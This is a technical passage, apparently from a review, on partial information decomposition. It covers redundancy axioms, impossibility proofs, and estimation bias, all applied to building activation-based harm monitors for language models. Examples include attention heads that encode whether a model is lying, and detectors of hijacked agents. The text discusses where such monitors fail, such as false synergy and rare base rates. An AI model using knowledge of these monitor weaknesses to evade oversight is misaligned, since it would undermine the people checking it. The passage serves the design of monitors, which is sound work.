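| I_min | 0.311 | 1 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0 |
| CCS | 0.104 | 0 |
| Specificity and ambiguity | 0.561 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.415 |

A fall in redundancy is strange because anything the sources share about the harm label should also be shared about a description that includes it. Target monotonicity is the requirement that adding detail to the target never lowers redundancy. Of these seven measures, only MMI satisfies it in every system, since a more detailed target can't reduce either source's mutual information with it. I_min rises in this example but can fall in others, as Bertschinger and colleagues noticed soon after Williams and Beer proposed the measure.

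Independent identity requires zero redundancy when the target is a full copy of two independent sources. Under target monotonicity, redundancy about any function of that copy, such as the AND label, can't be higher. If a measure satisfies both and can't be negative, its redundancy must be zero for every function of two independent sources. A measure that gives independent sources positive redundancy in the AND gate but none in the two-bit copy must let a finer label lower redundancy. Harder and colleagues call the redundancy in the AND gate mechanistic because it comes from how the target combines the sources, not from correlation between them.

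### One target, two totals

Mutual information obeys a chain rule. What a source reveals about someone's town and street is what it reveals about the town, plus what it reveals about the street to someone who already knows the town. Starting with the street gives the same total. The target chain rule asks the same of redundancy:

R(Y₁,Y₂) = R(Y₁) + R(Y₂|Y₁).

To get R(Y₂|Y₁), one computes the redundancy about Y₂ separately for each value of Y₁ and takes the average.

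Liardi and colleagues proved that this rule contradicts the axioms on which Williams and Beer built the method. There are three of these axioms:

- Symmetry: the order of the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases redundancy, and it changes nothing if the new source determines one that is already included.

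They imply that redundancy can't be negative or exceed the information either source carries about the target, so it is zero whenever one source carries none. They also imply that if each source determines the other, redundancy equals all the information either one carries about the target.

For the proof, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target consist of X₁ and Z.

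Take X₁ first:

1. The source X₂ carries no information about X₁, so R(X₁) = 0.
2. Someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from the source X₁, so R(Z|X₁) = 0.
3. The total is 0 bits.

Now take Z first:

1. Neither source alone carries any information about Z, so R(Z) = 0.
2. For someone who knows Z, each source determines the other, because the bits are equal if Z is 0 and opposite if Z is 1. Both sources then reveal X₁ completely, so R(X₁|Z) = 1.
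3. The total is 1 bit.

The target is the same in both cases, so its redundancy would have to be both 0 and 1. X₁ and Z together determine X₂, so this target is a relabelled two-bit copy. BROJA gives it a redundancy of 0, and I_min gives it 1.

Liardi and colleagues attribute the contradiction to how knowing part of the target can change the relationship between the sources. Knowing Z makes two independent bits either identical or opposite, while knowing X₁ makes one of the sources constant. Mutual information avoids this problem because it involves only one source.

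Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved the contradiction independently. Their main theorem assumes nonnegative atoms, the chain rule and invariance under relabelling, though the only relabelling it needs is swapping the target's two parts. Finn and Lizier had used the same example in 2018, but they also assumed the identity property and saw the result as a sign of problems with it. Matthias and colleagues showed that nonnegative atoms and the chain rule already imply the identity property, so dropping it as an assumption would not remove the contradiction.

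Only two of the 19 measures obey the chain rule, and this example shows the drawback of obeying it. The shared exclusions measure gives a total of 0.415 bits whether X₁ or Z comes first. The terms are 0.415 and 0 if X₁ comes first, and −0.585 and 1 if Z does. The measure therefore assigns positive redundancy about X₁, although X₂ carries no information about X₁, and negative redundancy about Z, although neither source carries information about Z.

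The negative value can be interpreted as shared knowledge that makes the true value of Z less likely. If both bits are 0, then Z is 0, and an observer of either bit knows that at least one of them is 0. Three equally likely cases remain, and Z is 0 in only one of them, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability that Z is 0 from a half to a third. The rest of what each observer knows raises it back to a half. The specificity and ambiguity measure also gives the same total of 1 bit in either order, but it does so by assigning X₁ and the unrelated X₂ a full bit of redundancy about X₁.

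### Three sources that share nothing in pairs

Another contradiction needs three sources but does not involve the chain rule. It arises in a system called the XOR-source-copy. Two of the sources are the attention heads from the earlier example of lying, whose bits are fair and independent. The third is a head that encodes the XOR of those bits, and the target is a record of all three bits.

The target has only four possible values, 000, 011, 101 and 110, so it contains 2 bits of information. Now make three assumptions:

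- No atom is negative.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.
- Two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that copies them (independent identity).

The proof has four steps:

1. Any two of the three sources are independent of each other, and together they determine the third. The target is therefore a relabelled copy of any pair of sources.
2. By relabelling invariance and independent identity, each pair has zero redundancy about the target.
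3. Each source alone carries 1 bit about the target. Since no pair shares anything and no atom is negative, no atom can contribute to more than one of these bits, so the atoms must add up to at least 3 bits.
4. The atoms must also add up to the information the three sources carry jointly, which is only 2 bits.

The lattice notation shows where the extra bit would have to go. Adding the three single-source informations and subtracting the joint information gives

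3 − 2 = I_∂({1}{2}) + I_∂({1}{3}) + I_∂({2}{3}) + 2 I_∂({1}{2}{3}) − (all atoms that no single source provides).

The result is 1. If no atoms are negative, the subtracted part can't raise the result, so at least one of the four redundant atoms must be positive. This contradicts step 2.

I_min avoids this problem by violating independent identity. It assigns 1 bit to the information that all three sources share and 1 bit to the information that any two of them provide jointly. A measure that satisfies both independent identity and relabelling invariance needs a negative atom. X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, so X₁'s bit is available either from X₁ alone or from the other two together, which places it at {1}{2,3}. By the same reasoning, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2} each hold 1 bit. These three atoms sum to 3 bits, but the total information is only 2 bits, so the atom {1,2}{1,3}{2,3}, the information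 available from every pair but from no single source, must be −1 bit.

Rauh and colleagues published the original version of this theorem in 2014, the first proof that widely accepted properties of PID could not all hold together. In 2025 Matthias and colleagues showed that the contradiction follows from weaker assumptions. The original proof used a general form of the identity property, but independent identity between single sources is enough. It also used the monotonicity axiom, which is unnecessary as a separate assumption, and relied on relabelling invariance without stating it. Matthias and colleagues also proved the theorem for any number of sources from three upward. The 2014 paper had asserted this general result but proved it only for three.

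All three assumptions are needed for the contradiction, since for each pair of them there is a decomposition that satisfies both. With only two sources there is no contradiction, because BROJA satisfies all three.

### Identical atoms and different totals

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* that replacing the rule that atoms must add up to the total with another rule for combining them cannot resolve the contradiction. Their proof, first released in 2025, compares two systems.

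One is the XOR-source-copy. The other consists of three separate XOR triples, nine bits in all, and each source holds one bit from each triple:

| | Triple 1 | Triple 2 | Triple 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | x₁ | x₄ | x₇ |
| Source 2 | x₂ | x₅ | x₈ |
| Source 3 | x₃ | x₆ | x₉ |

In each triple, the third bit is the XOR of the other two. The target consists of x₁, x₅ and x₉, which are independent, so it contains 3 bits. Source 1 alone provides x₁, and sources 2 and 3 can reconstruct it together, which puts 1 bit at {1}{2,3}. Similarly, x₅ puts 1 bit at {2}{1,3} and x₉ puts 1 bit at {3}{1,2}.

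These are the same three atoms that independent identity produces in the XOR-source-copy system, yet the sources carry 3 bits about the target in one system and 2 bits in the other. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no formula, including addition, can recover the total from the atoms. They argue that synergy belongs to a system as a whole, and that a lattice built from groups of sources can't represent it.

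This conclusion is too broad, however. The proof never determines the value of one of the 18 three-source atoms, {1,2}{1,3}{2,3}, in the XOR-source-copy. Under the usual rule for adding atoms, this atom is 0 for the nine-bit system and −1 for the XOR-source-copy, so the two systems don't have identical atoms. The result therefore doesn't apply to decompositions that allow negative atoms. Liardi and colleagues found a similar gap in a related proof by the same researchers, who say they derive the three-source contradiction without assuming nonnegative atoms but in fact use that assumption.

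Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) explain the overcounting more simply in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*. In an XOR triple, any two bits determine the third, so there is 1 bit of synergy about each of the three. These add up to 3 bits, but the triple's entropy is only 2 bits. For three variables, they propose a smaller set of ten atoms and a new rule for the total, which adds all ten and then subtracts one of the synergistic atoms, giving the correct 2 bits for the XOR triple. They argue that no such correction works for four or more variables.

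### What each way out costs

Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover to see how many of their 20 properties could hold together. If a researcher keeps Williams and Beer's axioms and uses only two sources, the known theorems rule out nothing except the target chain rule. With more sources, something else has to go. Giving up nonnegative atoms for three or more sources leaves 18 properties. Keeping them leaves 17 if the researcher drops relabelling invariance, or 16 if the researcher drops both identity properties. (These two options also exclude a symmetry between sources and target that no existing measure has.)

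The main measures have made their choices as follows. All of them are invariant under relabelling.

| Measure | No negative atoms | Target chain rule | Independent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No |
| MMI | Yes | No | No |
| BROJA | Yes (two sources only) | No | Yes |
| I_dep | Yes (two sources only) | No | Yes |
| CCS | No | No | Yes |
| Specificity and ambiguity | No | Yes | No |
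| Shared exclusions | No | Yes | No |

Ince, Finn and Lizier, and Makkeh and colleagues all defend accepting negative atoms. Defenders of the specificity and ambiguity measure and the shared exclusions measure usually argue that a negative atom represents misinformation. The drawback is that an atom no longer measures an amount of information that someone could send or use, since nobody can send −1 bit. Matthias and colleagues accept negative atoms in principle, but say that each measure's proponents must explain what its negative values mean.

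Allowing negative atoms is not enough to satisfy the chain rule. If the measure is invariant under relabelling, it must also violate one of two basic rules: that a source with no information about the target shares none, or that two sources which each determine the target share all of it. CCS satisfies both, so it can't satisfy the chain rule even though its atoms can be negative.

Matthias and colleagues defend PID in general by pointing to networks whose neurons learn by optimising PID quantities. These networks have learned supervised, unsupervised and memory tasks, which shows that the quantities can be useful even when their interpretation is disputed. This is weaker support for using PID in a monitor, because a training objective only has to produce a network that works, whereas a person responding to an alarm has to know what the number means.

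Chicharro is the main defender of dropping relabelling invariance. He argues that if redundancy can arise from the way a target combines its sources, then the target's components matter, and a pair of bits is not interchangeable with a four-valued label. Dropping the invariance removes the three-source contradiction, because the XOR-source-copy no longer has to be equivalent to a copy of each pair. Liardi and colleagues consider this option viable.

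Matthias and colleagues think relabelling invariance is the last property anyone should give up. They point out that uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They also constructed a decomposition without this property. It has nonnegative atoms and obeys the chain rule, but its results depend on the order of the target's parts. For the target made of X₁ and Z, it gives 2 bits of unique information if X₁ comes first, and 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy if Z comes first. Two teams with the same data could therefore report conflicting findings if they listed the parts in a different order.

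The most common choice is to drop the target chain rule, which 17 of the 19 measures don't satisfy. Defenders of this choice tend to care more about what an atom means in practice. For example, BROJA's link to decision problems doesn't depend on a chain rule, and Matthias and colleagues accept that a good practical interpretation may be worth losing the rule.

Without the chain rule, a researcher can't break the analysis of a complicated target into steps. The redundancy about a conversation's topic, plus the redundancy about the user's intent once the topic is known, need not equal the redundancy about both. Analysing intent first may give another total. Dropping the chain rule also doesn't avoid the three-source theorem, which doesn't depend on that rule.

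I_min and MMI drop independent identity. They can keep every atom nonnegative for any number of sources because they allow redundancy in the two-bit copy. But they can count information as redundant when the sources provide the same amount of it, even if its content differs, a confusion that Harder and colleagues objected to.

Giving up independent identity doesn't always lead to that confusion. Bertschinger and colleagues argued that the identity property need not hold if redundancy means what every observer knows. The shared exclusions measure follows this idea. Its 0.415 bits for the two-bit copy come from a specific statement that both observers know to be true, not from comparing amounts. Matthias and colleagues conclude that the identity property suits some notions of redundancy but not others, so nobody should require it of every measure.

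**Abandoning the lattice.** Kolchinsky questions the principle that ties redundancy to synergy in the lattice. That principle holds for ordinary sets, where the sizes of the sets and their overlaps determine the size of the union. If three sources carry 1 bit each and no pair overlaps, their union should be 3 bits, but the sources in the XOR-source-copy carry only 2 bits in total. Kolchinsky takes this as evidence that information doesn't behave like the contents of sets. He therefore defines redundancy and the sources' union separately, and defines synergy as the joint information beyond the union.

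The drawback is that the parts need not add up to the mutual information. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is then no longer a decomposition. If redundancy and unique information don't add up to what X₁ carries, at least one of them must be measuring something other than what its name implies. They make the same objection to the modified rule of Lyu and colleagues. Ay and colleagues took a less drastic approach, building a different lattice from ideas in cooperative game theory. It reconciles nonnegative atoms with the identity property but merges several kinds of redundancy that the original lattice separates.

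A researcher can also avoid some of the contradictions by restricting the systems a measure applies to. Merging a network's components into two sources avoids the three-source theorem, but not the conflict with the chain rule. Matthias and colleagues note that their counterexamples use only discrete variables, so a measure designed only for continuous variables might avoid both theorems. Such a measure would have limited use in a harm monitor, because the network's activations are continuous but the monitor's target is usually a label with a few discrete values.

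## Choosing sources, target and reference data inside a network

A measure computes atoms from a table of probabilities. To build that table, researchers must choose which parts of the network are the sources, what the target is and which conversations to collect. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* points out that the theory does not determine these choices, and recommends that researchers give a reason for each one and repeat the analysis with at least one alternative.

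Changing the target can change the whole result, even with the same activations and conversations. In the earlier example of lying, one head encodes whether the model represents a claim as true, and another encodes whether it is about to assert the claim. The two heads have 1 bit of synergy about whether the model is lying. If the target is instead whether the model asserts the claim, the second head has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. If the target is a later activation that stores both bits, the system is a two-bit copy, for which the measures give different results.

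### Neurons, heads, layers or probes

A source can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, the output of a probe or an expert. Some models divide a layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

Single neurons give the most detail as sources, but a full decomposition is impractical for more than five sources, and networks have far more neurons than that. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) therefore built image classifiers with layers of only five neurons. They treated each neuron as a source and the image's class as the target. From the atoms they computed how many neurons someone must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the class. This number fell during training and from one layer to the next.

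For a layer of ten neurons, they tried two shortcuts. The first was to decompose a random sample of five neurons, which they consider unsound. It misses any information that requires more than five neurons, and it can classify information as synergistic when a neuron outside the sample carries all of it alone. The second was to merge neurons into groups and use each group as a source. They proved that for groups of d neurons, the true average lies between the group value and d times that value. A group value of 1.2 therefore puts the true average between 1.2 and 2.4 for pairs of neurons, but between 1.2 and about 154 for groups of 128, a range too wide to be of much use.

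Merging sources also changes what the atoms mean. If the two heads in the lying example belong to the same layer and the builder uses layers as sources, their bit of synergy becomes unique information of that layer. Both descriptions are correct, but only the head-level one shows that the two heads need to be read together.

Probe outputs are convenient sources because each is a single number, and the atoms then describe the detectors that someone building a monitor might combine. But separate probes on the two heads in the lying example do no better than chance, so their outputs lose the synergy between the heads, and a decomposition that uses them as sources can't recover it.

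### What a summary discards

A head's output at each token is a vector, often of a hundred or more numbers. No dataset could fill a probability table for so many combinations, so researchers replace each vector with something simpler. Principal components keep the directions in which the activations vary most, which need not include the direction that matters for harm. Clustering replaces each vector with the label of a group of similar vectors. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) turns each step of a model's written reasoning into a vector and sorts the vectors into 10 clusters, so each step's label can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. A probe score keeps the one direction that best predicts a chosen label. Each token has its own score, so researchers also need a rule for combining scores across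 a conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists attention and moving averages among the techniques in recent probes.

The norm, or length, of the vector is simpler still, and Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used it for every attention head they studied. A norm discards direction. To see what this can do, suppose each head outputs a single number, so that its norm is the number without its sign. Here are two systems, each with four equally likely cases:

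| System | Head 1 | Head 2 | Target | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| B | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |

In system A the target is 1 when the signs differ, so the heads have 1 bit of synergy. The norms never vary, so they carry no information and have no synergy. In system B the sign of either head gives the target, so the heads have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Their norms match when the target is 0 and differ when it is 1, but neither norm is informative alone, so the norms have 1 bit of synergy and no redundancy.

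Summarising each source separately cannot increase the total information, but it can move information from one atom to another, as it does in system B. Synergy between the norms is therefore not evidence of synergy between the vectors.

The units of the sources can affect the redundancy. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, extended the shared exclusions measure to continuous variables by adding the probability densities of the two sources. Multiplying one head's activations by 10 divides its density by 10, which changes the redundancy without changing any mutual information. They advise rescaling sources whose scales are not comparable, and the right rescaling depends on what the variables represent.

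### What each target lets a monitor claim

If the target is a human label for harm, the atoms describe what an ideal decoder could learn about harm from the activations. Monitoring requires this information, but people have to label the conversations, and any mistakes they make become part of the target.

The model's output is easier to collect. For instance, a builder can automatically record whether the model refused a request, and the atoms then describe how well the activations predict refusal. But a model may refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, so refusal isn't the same as safety.

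Using a later activation as the target requires neither labels nor a classification of outputs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the later activity of the same heads. This target supports claims about how information persists and combines inside the network, but the calculation doesn't measure harm. Using the resulting atoms to raise alarms would require separate evidence that they change when the model misbehaves.

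None of these targets shows that the model uses the information. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about probes, and it applies equally to mutual information, which measures only whether the information is present. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) tested whether information is used where it is present in the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. They studied how expert the model's conversation partner is, on a four-level scale. Probes read this best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of the two runs. They measured the effect with a readout at the last layer, on a scale where 1 means that the whole difference got through. The effect was 0.01 when they added the difference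 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36, although probes could barely read the property by layer 40. The evidence comes from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap within a single layer of Gemma-2-9B. They used a separate network to split the activations into features, which are learned directions that are each active on few inputs. Removing features that a truth probe weighted heavily and that also strongly affected the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily but that did not strongly affect the answer flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In vision models that count objects, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found some activations that influenced the answer although probes read the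 count from them poorly, and others that were easy to read but had no influence.

A decomposition can't detect this difference from recorded activations alone. Liardi and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution, in which case no statistic computed from it can tell them apart. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a probe works on new examples like its training data. A stronger claim is that the same probe still works after researchers transform the inputs in ways that change the property it predicts. The strongest is that editing the activation changes what the model does. Atoms computed from one dataset support only the weakest claim.

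A monitor may not need the third claim. An alarm that detects harm from an activation can be accurate even if nothing later in the network depends on that activation. But in that case, further training could remove the information, and so break the alarm, without changing the model's behaviour.

### Networks without randomness

Mutual information also behaves oddly when one variable completely determines another, as in a network that adds no noise. Different inputs almost always produce different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the final state at the last token identifies the entire prompt in standard language models, for all parameter values except a set with probability zero. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. The complete activations of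 any one layer therefore identify the prompt too.

Some decompositions are trivial because a layer's complete activations determine the prompt. Suppose the sources are the complete activations of two layers, and the target is any label that depends only on the prompt. Each layer then determines the label, so each carries all the label's entropy. Under any measure with nonnegative atoms, all of this information is redundant, whichever layers and label the researcher chose. The result doesn't show how hard the label is to read from the activations, because mutual information ignores computational difficulty. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that a single correct input exists for each set of hidden states, and that the difficulty is in computing it efficiently.

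Using smaller parts doesn't necessarily help. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) observes that with infinite precision, any two inputs would almost certainly give different activations, so even one neuron's exact value could identify the input. If the target is an activation instead of a label, the total information may be infinite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that for common smooth activation functions, the information between a network's input and a layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If they are discrete, as text is, it is a constant that depends only on the data.

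Researchers have to blur the activations to get more interesting values, and the amount of blurring affects the result. One method is binning, which rounds each activation to one of a few values. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes activations that form separate clusters and carry 2 bits of information about the class. Bins narrower than the gaps between clusters recover the 2 bits, while wider bins recover almost none.

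Binning can also move information between atoms. In this system, the four cases are equally likely:

| First neuron | First neuron after binning | Second neuron | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | High | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | High | 0 | 1 |

The first neuron's exact value gives the label and the second neuron alone is uninformative, so the first has 1 bit of unique information. After binning, neither neuron is informative alone, but together they still determine the label, so the 1 bit of unique information becomes 1 bit of synergy.

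Another method is to add random noise. Suppose an earlier activation follows a bell curve and a later one is a copy of it plus bell-curve noise. The information between them is

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance).

This is 3.3 bits if the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, and 6.6 bits if it has a hundredth. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that such values reflect geometry, specifically how much the clouds of noise around different data points overlap. Geometry matters to a probe, which separates distant points more easily than close ones, but a value in bits has no meaning unless the researcher also reports the noise level.

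The cleanest solution is to study a network whose own activations take only a few values. Ehrlich and colleagues trained their image classifiers with only four or eight possible values per neuron, so the values they analysed were the ones the network computed with. The entropy of such a layer is at most the number of neurons times the logarithm of the number of values, or 15 bits for five neurons with eight values each. Developers often compress language models too, but much less. A layer of 4,096 numbers at 8 bits each can have up to 32,768 bits of entropy, more than enough to give every prompt its own activation.

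### Rare behaviour and balanced test data

The probabilities in the table also depend on which conversations the researcher collects. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the entropy of the harm label is

0.0001 × log₂(1/0.0001) + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) = 0.0015 bits.

No set of sources can carry more information about the label than the label's entropy. If no atom is negative, no single atom can exceed that limit either, so even a perfectly informative pair of heads can't have more than 0.0015 bits of synergy. (Measures that allow negative atoms can have positive atoms that add up to more than the total information.) Synergy could therefore never reach an alarm threshold of 0.2 bits in deployment, even though that threshold might seem reasonable on test data.

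Researchers usually avoid tiny numbers like this by testing on data in which about half the examples are harmful. But balancing the data changes more than the scale. Take the AND gate again, in which a conversation is harmful only if it concerns a dangerous pathogen and the user wants production instructions. Suppose each condition holds in one conversation in 100, independently, so that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Since both indicators relate to the label in the same way, I_min, MMI and BROJA agree that there is no unique information. They give the following values, in bits:

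| Data | Total | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 0.00147 | 0.00067 | 0.00081 | 55% |
| Half harmful, half typical harmless | 1 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 4% |
| Half harmful, half near misses | 1 | 0.311 | 0.689 | 69% |

Near misses are harmless conversations that meet exactly one of the two conditions. Typical harmless conversations meet neither, so either indicator alone can usually separate them from harmful ones, which makes the indicators look redundant. Separating near misses from harmful conversations requires both indicators. Switching the reference data from typical harmless conversations to near misses changes the sign of redundancy minus synergy. This difference is the co-information, which doesn't depend on the measure, so no choice of measure would prevent the change. *Claims of emergence* recommends dividing atoms by the total information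 or by the target's entropy before comparing conditions. That removes the difference in scale but not the change in the mixture of atoms, as the last column shows.

A builder can correct for a balanced test set if its examples are typical of their class. They keep the probabilities of the activations within each class, replace the half-and-half split with the real rate, and recompute the atoms. This turns the second row of the table into the first. It doesn't work for the third row, because near misses are not typical of harmless conversations.

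Ordinary detectors have the same problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a formula for a monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, at a base rate π:

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. Even when both are high, most flags can be false if harmful cases are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 0.9%, or about 111 false alarms for every correct one.

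*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the attack rate affects the precision of real detectors. One detector ranked a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 0.076, and at 0.1% it would be 0.004. The choice of harmless examples mattered about as much as the rate. At 2%, precision was 0.117 when they were all ordinary and 0.039 when they all resembled attacks. The formula can correct for a change in the rate when its other inputs carry over to the new data. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two datasets in which most cases were positive, but only 0.183 on a third in which about a tenth were, close to the 0.177 that the formula predicted.

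Atoms can also depend on whether the model has trained on the data. Late in training, the average number of neurons needed to obtain a piece of information in the image classifiers was higher on test images than on training images. The gap was particularly wide when Ehrlich and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them. Atoms computed on training data may therefore make information look easier to read than it will be in deployment.

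### From an average to one conversation

Pointwise values are the obvious bridge from an average over a dataset to an alarm about one conversation. For the detector above, with 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, they are:

| Conversation | Detector | Cases per million | Pointwise value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Fires | 90 | +6.48 |
| Harmful | Silent | 10 | −3.31 |
| Harmless | Fires | 9,999 | −0.013 |
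| Harmless | Silent | 989,901 | +0.0001 |

The average is 0.0006 bits, although the detector is very informative in the few cases that matter. A negative value means the detector's output made the true label less likely, as in the second row (a missed harm) and the third (a false alarm). The sizes of these values reflect how unexpected the label was, not how serious the mistake is. Each false alarm has a value near zero, even though the 9,999 of them would overwhelm a human reviewer.

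Negative pointwise redundancy similarly means that the information two heads share points towards the wrong label. Liardi and colleagues report that a negative average may also come from mechanistic redundancy, the kind found in the AND gate, so it does not necessarily indicate misinformation.

The builder could score a conversation without knowing its true label by assuming that it is harmful and computing log₂[p(harmful | activations)/p(harmful)]. Because p(harmful) is the same for every conversation, this score ranks conversations exactly as p(harmful | activations) does, which is what a probe estimates. A pointwise atom, such as the shared exclusions redundancy, can rank them differently, but no score computed from the activations can outperform an ideal probe.

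*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) avoids labels by making a piece of text the target. The sources are other passages, and the language model supplies the probabilities. The method measures how much each passage raises the log-probability of the target text, compared with a baseline in which attention to the passages is blocked. This gives pointwise values for each occurrence of a text, which a monitor could compute as soon as the model had written it. The values show which passages made the text more likely, but not whether the text is harmful.

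Another option is to compute atoms over a batch, such as the latest 1,000 conversations, and look for changes. If the target is a harm label and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, about 90% of such batches contain no harmful conversation, so the label is constant and every nonnegative atom is zero. A batch needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case, and someone has to label them. If the target is a later activation, no labels are needed, and the tokens of a single response can serve as the batch. But neighbouring tokens are closely related, so 100 of them provide much less evidence than 100 separate conversations.

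Halder and colleagues build a batch from a single input. For each solution to a mathematics problem, they have a second model write up to 50 variants with different numbers but the same steps. The target is the final answer, which varies with the numbers, so they can estimate how much of a step's information about the answer was already available from earlier steps. This method wouldn't carry over directly to a harm label. If every variant of a harmful conversation is also harmful, the label has no entropy, so there is no information about it to decompose.

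## Estimating the terms from high-dimensional activations

Researchers don't know the true joint distribution of the sources and target, so they must estimate the atoms from a finite sample. Every estimator relies on an assumption, such as that a few bins represent each variable well enough, that the variables are Gaussian, or that a trained network can extract the information. Most estimators also work with only one measure, so choosing an estimator often means choosing a definition of redundancy too.

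### Counting after binning

The simplest estimator sorts each source's values into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs with each label, and treats the frequencies as probabilities. It works with any measure, but on average it overestimates the information.

To see why, suppose the sources have nothing to do with a balanced yes-or-no label. A cell of the table (one combination of bins) that contains ten conversations will have exactly five of each label only about a quarter of the time. Any other split makes the cell look informative, and no split can make it look less informative than an even one. The errors therefore add up instead of cancelling. For large samples, the inflation of a mutual information term is roughly

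(s − 1)(t − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where s is the number of source cells, t is the number of target values and N is the number of samples.

With ten bins per source and 1,000 samples, each single-source term is too high by 9/1,386, or about 0.0065 bits. The two sources together have 100 cells, so the joint term is too high by 99/1,386, or about 0.071 bits. MMI's synergy is the joint term minus the larger single-source term, so it comes out at about 0.065 bits when the true value is zero. Other measures that don't allow negative atoms have a similar bias. Their redundancy here lies between 0 and 0.0065 bits, which puts synergy between 0.058 and 0.065 bits.

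The false synergy also varies by only about 0.01 bits between samples of 1,000, so a researcher who repeated the study with the same sample size would seem to replicate the finding.

The inflation depends heavily on the number of bins:

| Bins per source | Joint cells | Inflation of joint term | Inflation of each single term | False MMI synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
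| 5 | 25 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.071 | 0.0065 | 0.065 |

With 20 bins per source, there are 400 cells and an average of 2.5 conversations per cell. The formula gives an inflation of 0.29 bits for the joint term, and the actual inflation is higher. Using fewer bins reduces the inflation but loses more of the activation's detail.

Estimation error affects synergy most because synergy is computed by subtracting other terms from the joint term. The joint term has by far the most cells, so it is inflated the most, and the subtraction removes little of that inflation. Subtraction also makes random error larger relative to the result. Suppose the joint term is 0.90 bits and the larger single term is 0.85, each with an error of up to 0.02, or about 2%. MMI's synergy is then 0.05 bits, but the true value could be from 0.01 to 0.09, an error of up to 80%.

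### A behaviour seen once in 10,000 inputs

The inflation formula doesn't include the base rate, so a rare behaviour produces about as much false synergy as a common one. But the rare behaviour's label has an entropy of only 0.0015 bits, so the same error is a much larger share of it. With ten bins per source, 500,000 conversations give about 0.00013 bits of false synergy, or 9% of the label's entropy. Reducing that to below 1% takes about 5 million conversations.

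The formula fails for much smaller samples. At 1,000 conversations, it gives an impossible value, 44 times the label's entropy. Most samples of that size contain no harmful conversation, so the estimate is zero.

The estimates also have random error. A sample of 500,000 conversations contains about 50 harmful ones, give or take 7, and the atoms are roughly proportional to that number, so this variation alone makes them uncertain by about 14%. With 5 million conversations and 500 harmful ones, the uncertainty is about 4%. Using two bins per source instead of ten would cut the false synergy by a factor of 45 but wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

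Harmful examples are therefore the scarce resource. A builder who can collect 500 typical ones from other sources doesn't need to label 5 million conversations, because the correction for balanced test sets also applies here.

### Gaussian formulas

Assuming that all the variables follow a joint bell curve avoids bins altogether. The only input is then the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of numbers varies together. For Gaussian vectors,

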